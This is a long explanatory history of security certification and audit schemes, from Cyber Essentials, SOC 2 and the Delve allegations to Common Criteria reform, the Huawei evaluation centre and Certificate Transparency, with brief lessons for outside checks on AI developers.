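In 2014, Britain introduced a cheaper scheme, Cyber Essentials, which requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts and defences against malware. For the ordinary certificate, the company answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the company's systems.

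The British government says that organisations with these controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Insurance claims are a better measure than most in this field because they record losses rather than paperwork. But companies choose whether to apply, and those that do may already be more careful than others. This selection could make certified companies look better even if certification changed little, whereas with TRUSTe it made certified sites look worse than the rest. Comparing claims from the same companies before and after certification would help separate the effect of certification from that of selection.

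The list is at least short enough for a small business to follow and an assessor to check, and it specifies the protections instead of letting each company choose its own. But it is aimed at common attacks, and a company that expects a skilled attacker to target it would need much more.

### Automated compliance and the Delve allegations

By the 2020s many software companies could not sell to large customers without a SOC 2 report. Chio, the chief executive of Coverbase, which sells software for vetting suppliers, writes that purchasing teams demand the report and tend to move on once they have it. Start-ups therefore wanted the report quickly. Vendors of compliance software offered to collect evidence from a company's systems and prepare its documents, after which an accounting firm would do the audit.

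Some providers brought the auditor in-house. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes one company that sells the software and owns the licensed firm that performs the audit. Its customers report audits up to 60% faster. The arrangement saves time because the auditor can ask for the right evidence from the start. But an auditor who rejects the evidence is rejecting work done with the company's own software.

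Delve, a compliance start-up founded by two MIT dropouts and valued at $300 million, became the best-known test of this market. Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* that an anonymous author published a long post on 18 March 2026 accusing the company of faking its customers' compliance. The author, DeepDelver (2026), wrote in *Delve* that the company had misled hundreds of customers into believing they were compliant.

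IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports allegations that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the accuser, a former client, also alleged that the supposedly American auditors were shells for foreign certification mills.

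Delve's founders denied this. In a video on 3 April, they said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and called them "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Delve said that its document templates were only starting points. Its chief executive conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. TechCrunch reported that Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free repeat audits, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university.

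No one disputes that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways", or that technology companies distanced themselves from it. Neither fact shows that Delve committed fraud, since investors and customers may leave to protect their own reputations. Delve's promise to remove substandard auditors is more telling, because it means that Delve thought some firms in its network were not good enough, but it does not establish that anyone invented evidence.

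Repeat audits could settle much of the argument if Delve's customers hired auditors with no ties to the company and published how many of the original findings held up. Customers have a reason to want an answer, because IANS warns that liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it. Some of these customers also handle health data covered by federal law, and believing that they complied would not keep patients' data safe.

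The scandal prompted wider claims about the market. *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from RISCPoint, a company with an interest in the subject, compares the industry to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron fraud. One start-up is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the two cases do share a real weakness because the company under examination paid the examiner in both. With SOC 2, the software provider may also introduce the company to the audit firm, and an audit firm that depends on those introductions has a reason to keep the provider happy.

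Automation can also give assessors more direct evidence. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x, under which cloud providers replace much of their written documentation with evidence that software can read, some of it taken directly from running systems. A record from a live system is harder to fake than a policy copied from a template, and it can show changes soon after they happen. With access from inside, software should also be able to check more than the 31 of 340 answers that a PCI scanner could verify from outside.

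An AI developer could give an assessor this kind of direct access to its safety test records. Software could then confirm that each required test had run on the final version of a model before release. An expert would still have to judge whether the tests were hard enough to reveal problems.

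## 2009–2026: Product certification is narrowed, sped up and measured

By 2007 even people who wanted the Common Criteria to succeed thought it cost too much. Jonathan Shapiro told Route Fifty that the scheme was sound and evaluation did some good, but that it was "not cost-effective". Buyers complained that evaluated products were out of date, and they could not tell from an assurance level whether two firewalls had passed the same tests. The United States and its partners responded by writing fixed tests for each kind of product. France and Germany limited evaluations to a few weeks of work, most of it spent attacking the product. The European Union set up a common scheme that imposes duties on vendors after certification.

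### Fixed tests for each kind of product

NIAP, the American certification body, acted first. *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon* (Carothers, 2009) reported that NIAP would drop its protection profiles for "medium robustness". The NSA also withdrew a high-robustness profile for separation kernels, small programs that keep different users' data apart on one computer, because it had found the profile too costly and complex to apply to ordinary commercial machines and had trouble keeping the assurance current as products changed. In 2013, according to the equipment seller Black Box, NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels and began requiring products to meet a protection profile.

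The new profiles specify tests as well as requirements. A profile for routers might require the device to lock out anyone who enters too many wrong passwords, and require the laboratory to check this by entering that many. Every laboratory does much the same work, so a vendor gains less by looking for a lenient one. Government agencies, vendors, laboratories and academics write the profiles together. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) promises vendors more predictability, greater speed and lower cost, but gives no figures. National security agencies must still buy products that comply with NIAP's programme, so vendors that want to sell to them must accept its profiles.

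Other countries followed more slowly. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records an agreement to develop collaborative protection profiles, which several countries write together with vendors and laboratories. All the nations liked the idea, but two objected to limiting mutual recognition of other certificates to EAL2. The limit was adopted anyway, and BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that since September 2014 countries have had to recognise evaluations based on a collaborative profile, but other evaluations only up to EAL2, down from EAL4. Each country now relies on foreign laboratories for simpler work, which is easier to do consistently.

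Almost a year after the 2012 agreement, the testing laboratory atsec (2013) counted 119 profiles on the official website, none of them collaborative. It blamed the member countries for never specifying how competent laboratories and certification bodies had to be, or supervising them closely enough to make their results comparable. The first collaborative profiles, including one for network devices, came out in February 2015, according to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*.

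In *US NIAP Overview*, NIAP's director Rolf (2025) counted 52 profiles and 81 evaluations in fiscal year 2024. Network devices made up 48% of the evaluations, application software 26% and operating systems 5%. In early 2006 NIAP was receiving products at a rate of 60 to 84 a year, so the simpler process does not seem to have attracted many more products.

A new kind of product may have no profile. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, surveyed organisations that make or use computer products. About 46% of the makers who answered the question agreed a missing profile made certification difficult. One respondent said the Common Criteria had no method for products whose security functions run partly in the cloud. The team recruited many participants through Common Criteria events and forums, and 61% worked for organisations operating in Australia, so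 the 46% figure may not apply to makers generally. But the makers of AI agents would face both obstacles, because agents are new and many depend on a model running on the developer's servers.

### The US gives up on evaluating whole operating systems

In March 2014 NIAP stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features, using tightly defined tests. The Orange Book was mainly a standard for evaluating whole operating systems, so this reversed 30 years of American policy.

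Lipner traces the change to the late 1990s, when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products. Evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. By 2005 some national schemes were questioning their own methods, and the member countries eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit.

Operating systems still receive certificates. atsec's *Common Criteria Evaluation* lists a July 2026 evaluation of Apple's macOS 26 against a protection profile. A buyer can conclude that the features the profile covers passed its tests, but not that anyone examined the whole system in depth.

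*Activité du centre de certification*, a set of slides from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes a "divorce" between two certification practices. The United States and Britain mainly favoured collaborative profiles without robustness tests, while most European countries kept these tests, in which evaluators try to defeat a product's protections.

### Who benefits from the profiles

Collaborative profiles were supposed to stop companies from using evaluations against their competitors. Ross Anderson argues in *Assurance and Sustainability* that outside Europe the opposite happened, and that vendors have "completely captured" the scheme. He cites the 2020 catalogue, where American companies offered certified firewalls and routers, and Japanese companies offered printers and fax machines. He writes that a certified fax machine just behaves as one would expect a fax machine to, and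 does not encrypt faxes. He adds that a company selling electronic signature systems can use a collaborative profile that counts as EAL4, and that most customers cannot tell this from a deeper evaluation under the old rules.

The catalogue shows which products vendors chose to certify, but not who decided what the profiles would require. Better evidence would be drafts showing that vendors had removed tests their products might fail. Anderson says smart-card companies pushed laboratories to demand that makers of other encryption products also develop them on computers cut off from the internet. He thinks this would not stop a capable attacker but would burden competitors that rely on cloud services. If he is right, vendors can distort requirements by making them too strict as well as too weak.

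Anderson also complains that vendors submit the easy parts of a product for evaluation, such as the code that starts it, and leave out most of the operating system. NIAP addressed this in February 2025. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* explains that a profile must now cover a product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". Under such a rule, a laboratory could not test only the login page of an AI agent sold for handling email and then certify the agent.

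### Twenty-five days to break a product

France also limited the cost, by fixing how much time evaluators spend on a product. Its First-Level Security Certification (CSPN, from the French initials) began as a trial in August 2008 and became permanent in May 2011, according to ANSSI's *Critères pour l’évaluation en vue d’une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2020). Germany later created a similar scheme, BSZ, and the two countries agreed to recognise each other's certificates. A European standard, EN 17640, has since set out a common method for fixed-time evaluations.

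ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022) gives the rules that the French and German schemes share. The normal budget for an evaluation is 25 person-days, plus 10 if the product relies on encryption for essential security functions. The maximum is 50 days, plus the same 10 for encryption. If a product is too large for that, the vendor must split it into separate evaluations or use another scheme.

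An evaluation proceeds as follows:

1. The certification body checks that the security target has a sensible scope and does not mislead.
2. The laboratory checks that the claimed features exist and work as described, reviews the user instructions and analyses any encryption.
3. The laboratory tries to break the product, looking for known flaws as well as new ones. It assumes an attacker of "enhanced-basic" ability, the second-lowest of the four ratings that smart-card laboratories use.
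4. The laboratory sends its report to the certification body before the vendor sees it. The body questions the evaluators at a meeting, can order more tests, and confirms or overturns their verdict.

Unlike under the Common Criteria, the vendor may not change the product during the evaluation, even to fix a bug. A product with a serious flaw should therefore fail, so the pass rate reflects the quality of the products vendors submit.

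A chart in ANSSI's slides appears to show that 105 products were certified between 2009 and 2017 and roughly 70 to 80 were not, a pass rate of 55% to 60%. Vendors may have abandoned some of the projects that were not certified. Even so, a scheme that turns down a large share of applicants gives buyers more information than one that nearly everyone passes eventually.

Twenty-five days is too short for an exhaustive search, but the certification report must state how many days the evaluators spent. Buyers of AI agents would find the same figure useful, because if a laboratory reports that it failed to hijack an agent by prompt injection, they need to know how long it tried.

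The CSPN scheme fixed how long the laboratory spent on an evaluation, but not how long ANSSI, the certification body, took to issue a certificate. In the second half of 2016, certificates took an average of one month from the laboratory's first report. A year later, they took more than four months. ANSSI attributed the delay to repeated laboratory reports and to a sharp rise in applications while its staff stayed the same size. The number of certificates rose from 14 in 2016 to 32 in 2017.

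### The European scheme

In 2017 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide certification system. In its slides, ANSSI objected that the proposal let private bodies issue certificates at every level and let one organisation both test and certify a product. It also objected that the proposal provided only for checks that products conformed to requirements, and that it relied on accreditation alone to assess laboratories. ANSSI thought accreditation could not establish evaluators' technical competence.

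The first scheme under the resulting law is the EUCC, which has operated since 2025, is based on the Common Criteria and still includes attack testing. The Common Criteria grade the search for vulnerabilities from 1 to 5. According to atsec, the EUCC's "substantial" level covers grades 1 and 2, and "high" covers grades 3 to 5. CSPN and BSZ use grade 3, so they test for resistance to a more capable attacker than any "substantial" evaluation does, although an EUCC laboratory also examines the vendor's design and development documents.

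An EUCC certificate is valid in every member state, normally for up to five years. The holder must watch for vulnerabilities, analyse their effect on the certified product and report serious ones to the certification body. The certification body monitors whether holders do this and can suspend or withdraw a certificate. These duties address the complaint that vendors could leave flaws unrepaired once they had a certificate.

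The EUCC is now in use alongside older schemes. Of the ten evaluations that atsec lists from February to July 2026, two were under the EUCC and eight used protection profiles under American, Swedish or German schemes. One of the two EUCC products was a separation kernel evaluated at an enhanced EAL4. The NSA had withdrawn its own protection profile for separation kernels.

### Matching certificates to known flaws

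None of the reformers had good data on whether deeper evaluations produced safer products. Janovsky and colleagues collected the best data so far by downloading the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software compared each product's maker, name and version with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists published flaws and the products they affect.

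The software linked 362 certificates, about 7%, to at least one flaw. The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

Of the matched flaws, 59% became public after the product was certified. This is weak evidence that the laboratories did poor work, since people will find flaws in any product that stays in use for years. The other 41% were already public when the product was certified, which looks worse, but the documents do not show whether the certified version included a fix.

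Certificates rarely seem to have ended because of a published vulnerability. The researchers found 43 that were valid for less than a year, and matched only two of those to a vulnerability.

They then asked whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder flaws, counting only flaws published while the certificate was valid. They used Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from −1 (one ranking is the exact reverse of the other) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to +1 (complete agreement).

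Suppose five products rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by assurance level, and 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2 by the severity of their flaws. If d is the difference between a product's two ranks, n is the number of products and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here Σd² is 36 and n is 5, so ρ is −0.8, which means that products with higher levels mostly had milder flaws. The table shows some of the real results, for the overall assurance level and for the separate Common Criteria grades for parts of an evaluation.

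| What the evaluation graded | ρ with number of flaws | ρ with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Control over which items the vendor tracks as the product changes | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Statement of security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14 |
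| Process for repairing reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The assurance level had essentially no relationship with the number of flaws (ρ = −0.02), and chance could easily explain a correlation that small. Its correlation with severity (ρ = −0.28) is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Squaring −0.28 gives 0.08, so the assurance level accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking.

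The association may also have causes other than the evaluation. Severity scores tend to be higher for flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, and products with high levels may be types that are less exposed to networks. A vendor that can afford a deep evaluation may also employ better engineers. These figures show no benefit from the process for repairing flaws, perhaps because vendors with a good process publish more of the flaws they find.

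The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certification itself helps. The most common mistakes, such as failing to check input properly, were similar to those in open-source software. Janovsky and colleagues also left smart cards, the products with the best reputation for attack testing, out of this analysis because the smart card industry seldom reports flaws to the database. They had matched only two flaws to smart cards, one of them ROCA.

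Some matched flaws were in parts of a product that the laboratory never examined. One network camera was certified on the assumption that the local network could always be trusted, so the laboratory probably did not test the camera's network connection. Buyers might still reasonably expect a certified camera to be safe to connect.

Within these limits, the figures give some reason to doubt the Common Criteria countries' conclusion that deep evaluation was worthless. The grades for testing and for the vulnerability search were more closely associated with milder flaws than the grade for stating objectives was, and that grade assesses a document. The American reform made results easier to compare by cutting both documents and open-ended attacks. It may have been right to cut many of the documents but wrong to cut the attacks. The pattern is only suggestive, though, because the grade for controlling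 changes, which also involves a lot of paperwork, had the strongest association of all.

### Changes after certification

Under a procedure called assurance continuity, a vendor can sometimes keep an updated product certified without a new evaluation. The vendor analyses how each change affects security and classifies it as minor or major. If the certification body accepts that the changes are minor, it issues a maintenance update that extends the certificate to the new version. Major changes go back to a laboratory, which can reuse some of its earlier work. In late 2017 ANSSI had 22 products under maintenance and another 68 under surveillance, which involves periodic re-examination.

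The procedure makes it cheaper to keep a repaired product certified, but the certification body relies on an analysis by the company that wants the certificate. The public cannot read that analysis. Janovsky and colleagues found 25 maintenance updates that followed the publication of a flaw in the certified product, and read the documents to see how the vendors had handled the flaw.

In one case, the vendor changed the instructions so that a vulnerable feature, off by default, would stay off, but apparently left the feature in the product. Another update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. In several other cases, the vendor argued that the flaws fell outside the certificate's scope and gave its reasons only in the confidential analysis.

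A flaw can fall outside the certification's scope if, for example, it affects a component that the certified configuration never uses. But buyers who run the product in another configuration still need to know about it. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the impact analysis with each update, including every flaw the vendor considered and the reason for setting any aside.

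## 2010–2026: A resident laboratory for Huawei and public logs for certificate authorities

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement meant to manage the risk of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, in Britain's phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it. The staff grew to about 40 people, who worked full time on Huawei's equipment. By comparison, a French fixed-time evaluation normally gives the laboratory 25 days with a product.

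### Who controlled the Huawei centre

In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether the centre was independent enough of Huawei's headquarters. According to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the committee wanted the intelligence agency GCHQ to employ the staff, or at least wanted stronger oversight. The government let Huawei keep running the centre and set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of GCHQ's cyber security arm, later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chaired the board. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and the network operators BT and Vodafone. If the members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say.

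The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how the government limited Huawei's influence over the centre. Every permanent employee needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff. The NCSC approved the list of products to examine and reviewed the staff's technical competence each year. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence at the government's expense.

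The Huawei centre reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, whereas Common Criteria vendors could repair a flaw before anyone else heard of it. In 2019 the centre found a flaw serious enough to matter nationally, and Huawei had to wait for the full details while the operators protected their networks.

So although Huawei paid, it could not choose a lenient laboratory or keep the results to itself. The controls sometimes lapsed. In 2019 Huawei received three reports on minor flaws before the NCSC or the operators did, and in 2020 it delivered hardware late for six of nine requests. Ernst & Young found no major concerns, but it was not asked to judge the quality of the testing. More seriously, a contractual matter in 2020 limited which products the NCSC could choose for the centre to examine, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*.

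### What the centre found

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. Many of the flaws were basic, such as default passwords and programs that an attacker could crash with a malformed message. The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had planted the flaws.

Access to source code also let the centre judge how Huawei developed its software. The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. The newer one had only six complete copies, but it still contained code that appeared vulnerable to ten published OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

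Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe commands for copying data, which check that the data will fit in the space set aside for it. On a circuit board that handled outside traffic, about 11% of the calls to one family of commands and 22% of the calls to another used unsafe versions. In some places a programmer had given an unsafe command a safe-sounding name, so a reviewer searching the code for unsafe names would have missed it. The oversight board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

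The NCSC also tested Huawei's account of its own procedures. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components, with some evidence that staff followed it. The NCSC's experts then picked one component, OpenSSL, and had queries run on the live development database. They found that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws, which an auditor who relied on the presentation would have missed.

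### Matching the inspected code to the running code

Inspecting source code is useful only if the networks run software built from it. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Binaries are much harder for people to read than source code. Huawei could in principle have given the centre one set of source code and shipped binaries built from another, whether deliberately or by mistake.

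The inspectors usually check by building the product themselves. They compile the source code they have examined, using the same compiler and settings, and compare the result with the binary that operators received. If the two match, or if the inspectors can explain every difference, they know they examined the right code. This "binary equivalence", as the board called it, does not show that the code is good.

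The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting and sending only the source code for the features British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017, so the centre had been inspecting an incomplete copy for about six years.

Even with the full code, the centre struggled to match it to the software Huawei shipped. Some of Huawei's compilers were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. The build computers still held files from earlier builds. By early 2019 the centre had matched one product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. A year later the centre had verified eight builds.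 But Huawei still treated the matching as a special project for Britain, and in 2019 the country's four operators were using five different versions of its 5G base station. Each version had to be examined separately.

This history casts doubt on the board's early verdicts. In its 2017 annual report, the board concluded that the centre had fulfilled its obligations to provide assurance that risks from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". A year later, it could offer "only limited assurance". By then the centre had learned more about the equipment, which had probably not become much worse in a year. Some of the earlier confidence had rested on reviews of code that nobody had matched to the code running on the networks.

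An assessor of an AI agent faces a similar question, because the developer may test one version of a model and serve customers another, or change the instructions and safeguards around it. Comparing files could show that the model is the same, but the comparison would have to cover the surrounding software too.

### What Huawei repaired

Huawei fixed most of the individual flaws the centre reported, though not always well. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei repaired them on time, but the repair added a command that switched off the product's other protections. Huawei later rewrote some of the faulty code, and the centre examined it again. The board reported that in 2020 Huawei effectively fixed every vulnerability the centre had found.

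The most difficult repair was replacing an old operating system that would soon lose its maker's ordinary support. Huawei took 18 months to begin replacing it in the networks. Huawei and the operators updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still to be fixed.

Huawei did much less to improve how it wrote software. British officials first demanded proper control over versions and build tools in 2010. In 2016 the centre reported many of the remaining faults, and Huawei rejected the findings. Huawei later accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board called this a proposed budget "for as yet unspecified activities". In 2021 the board reported "no overall improvement" over the previous year towards the quality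 the NCSC expected, though it acknowledged that the pandemic had caused disruption.

Part of the explanation is that the board could not order operators to stop buying from Huawei, and it wrote that it had no remit even to influence their decisions. The NCSC could direct specific repairs to equipment already in Britain, but regarded this as a last resort. Britain was also one customer among many, so repairing a British product cost Huawei far less than changing how the whole company worked.

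### How the arrangement ended

In May 2019 the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology, and in May 2020 it extended the restrictions to many products made abroad with American tools. The centre was part of Huawei's British company, so the new rules appeared to stop Huawei from giving it affected equipment and designs. The NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing the risk was "not viable" while this continued, a conclusion it had not drawn from the centre's findings.

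On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not under sanctions. But Huawei would have to redesign its products with other chips, perhaps made with new and untested tools. The NCSC doubted that the centre could examine such products at the same rate, or that it could gain confidence in them at all.

In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It made this legally binding in October 2022 through notices to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* reports that the NCSC said the reason was the sanctions and their effect on future equipment, and that the risk had otherwise been manageable.

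Operators could keep some other Huawei equipment if it had been through a security evaluation. The *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction* named the centre as the place to send it for evaluation, while the *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* required evaluation under the "relevant Risk Mitigation Strategy". Companies House, the official register, still listed the centre's holding company as active in 2024.

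Public reporting on the centre's work had stopped earlier. The annual reports had been unusually frank, but City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that none had appeared since 2021. The government has since ended the oversight board's work and says that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Outsiders could learn what the centre found only as long as a few officials chose to tell them.

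### DigiNotar passed its audits

Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for the identity of websites. When someone visits a bank's site, the browser looks for a certificate that links the site's name to an encryption key and is digitally signed by an authority the browser trusts. These certificates confirm who controls a web address, not whether a product is secure. Browsers trust dozens of authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site. Visitors to even a well-run bank's site are therefore exposed to the most careless of these authorities, much as buyers under mutual recognition relied on the most careless laboratory.

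Browser makers require each certificate authority to pass a yearly audit. As in ordinary company audits, the authority hires and pays the auditor, who examines its procedures, physical security and a sample of its records.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government, had passed its audits when an intruder broke into its network in June 2011. In July the intruder issued a certificate that was valid for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not warn the public. The deception was exposed at the end of August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because Google had built into it a list of the authorities that Google's own sites used, and DigiNotar was not on the list.

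The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated and counted at least 531 false certificates. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had received the false Google certificate. It would have let someone in control of the network read users' email. Fox-IT found that DigiNotar's public web servers ran outdated software and that a single administrator's login gave access to all the servers that issued certificates. The intruder had tampered with the records, so DigiNotar could not produce a full list of the certificates it had issued. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

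Some of these weaknesses probably existed when the auditors visited, so a better audit might have found them. But a yearly audit could not have revealed a false certificate issued the following month. Google could recognise the certificate as false at once because it had not requested it, but it needed a way to see it.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Google's engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published a design for this in 2013, called *Certificate Transparency*. Authorities enter their certificates in public logs, which anyone can read. The process has four steps:

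1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several logs run by different organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the promises to the certificate. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018, and rejects a certificate without them.
4. Website owners, researchers and companies that sell monitoring read the logs and look for certificates that nobody requested.

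The logs are append-only, meaning operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The logs rely on a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a log holds four certificates: a, b, c and d. Leaving out some technical details, the log computes a fingerprint of each, then combines them in pairs:

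H_ab = H(H(a), H(b)) and H_cd = H(H(c), H(d)).

It combines these into a single fingerprint of the whole log, called the root,

R₄ = H(H_ab, H_cd),

and signs it. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies H(d) and H_ab. Anyone who has c can compute H(c), combine it with H(d) to get H_cd, and combine that with H_ab. If the result equals R₄, c is in the log. The number of fingerprints needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30.

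A second proof shows that the operator has not rewritten the log. Suppose it adds four more certificates, whose combined fingerprint is H_efgh. The new root should be

R₈ = H(R₄, H_efgh).

A watcher who kept R₄ asks for H_efgh, applies H to the pair and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had deleted or altered b, the first half of the log would no longer produce R₄, and the check would fail.

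A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of its log and show a clean one to the website's owner. Watchers can catch this by comparing the signed roots they receive. Requiring promises from more than one operator also helps, because the operators would have to collude. Browsers generally rely on the promises rather than asking a log for proof at each visit, since asking would tell the operator which sites people were visiting.

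The logs do not stop a certificate authority from issuing a false certificate. Someone may use it for hours or days before the site's owner notices, and the owner of a small site may never check the logs.

### Browser makers can end an authority's business

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued it. Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and at first reported 23 test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for names that nobody had registered.

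In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Through them, Google discovered that partner companies had been issuing certificates in Symantec's name with little supervision. Google said the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec replied that only 127 had been issued improperly. Both figures may have been right, because Google counted every certificate the poorly supervised partners had handled. Google decided it could no longer rely on Symantec's checks, and Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's existing certificates in stages during 2018. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

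The logs provided the first evidence in this case, but someone still had to investigate what had happened inside Symantec. Google could compel answers because websites won't buy certificates that Chrome rejects. Google had much less access to Symantec than the Huawei board had to Huawei, but it had much more power.

Entrust lost its place over conduct that was less obviously dangerous. In 2024 it discovered that it had issued about 26,000 certificates without a required link to its policies. The rules required it to revoke them within days, but it delayed, saying customers needed more time. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and from November 2024 Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates. Chrome used the dates in the logs' signed promises to tell new certificates from old ones, so Entrust could not have evaded the cut-off by backdating.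 Websites could keep using existing certificates until they expired. Entrust then sold its certificate business to another authority, Sectigo.

Phasing out trust in this way made it practical to punish even a large authority without breaking thousands of websites overnight. But a handful of companies hold this power, and Google has a conflict of interest because it also runs a certificate authority. Outsiders can use public incident reports and logs to judge Google's reasons for distrusting an authority, but they cannot overrule its decision.

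### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Authorities can revoke a certificate, but browsers do not reliably check for revocation, because checking slows each visit and the service that answers may be unavailable. A certificate's expiry date takes effect without this check. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages.

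| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

No member voted against the change. In 2019, certificate authorities had voted down a proposal for the 398-day limit, which Apple then imposed through its Safari browser.

Renewal every few weeks is practical because software can do it. To renew a basic certificate, the authority confirms that the applicant still controls the web address, which takes seconds. The maker of an encryption module may wait many months for a certificate, so a 47-day limit there would leave almost nothing certified. Short lifetimes suit checks that are quick to repeat. Renewal reconfirms only the fact that was checked, so a fraudulent shop that controls its web address can renew as easily as an honest one.

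### Which facts can go in a public log

Finding the misnamed commands in Huawei's software took experts with the source code and time to read it, and no log would have revealed them. But public logs let thousands of people check certificate authorities' work without needing anyone's permission, and that checking did not depend on a report the British government could stop publishing.

Public logs work well for certificates for reasons that don't apply to most security evidence. A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it gives away little, although companies have revealed unannounced products through the web addresses in their certificates. The site's owner knows whether a logged certificate is genuine. An authority can't keep an embarrassing certificate out of the logs, because browsers would then reject the certificate.

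An AI developer that wants to show it tested a model before release, but must keep the tests secret, could put a fingerprint of the test report in a public log. If it later gave the report to an assessor, the assessor could confirm that the report existed when the fingerprint was logged and had not changed since. The fingerprint would not show whether the report was accurate, or whether the developer had a second report with worse results that it never logged. Browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, but no similar check would force a developer to log every test. To look for missing reports, the assessor would need access to the developer's own records, like the access the NCSC's experts had to Huawei's database in Shanghai.

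## 2021–2026: Outside checks on AI developers

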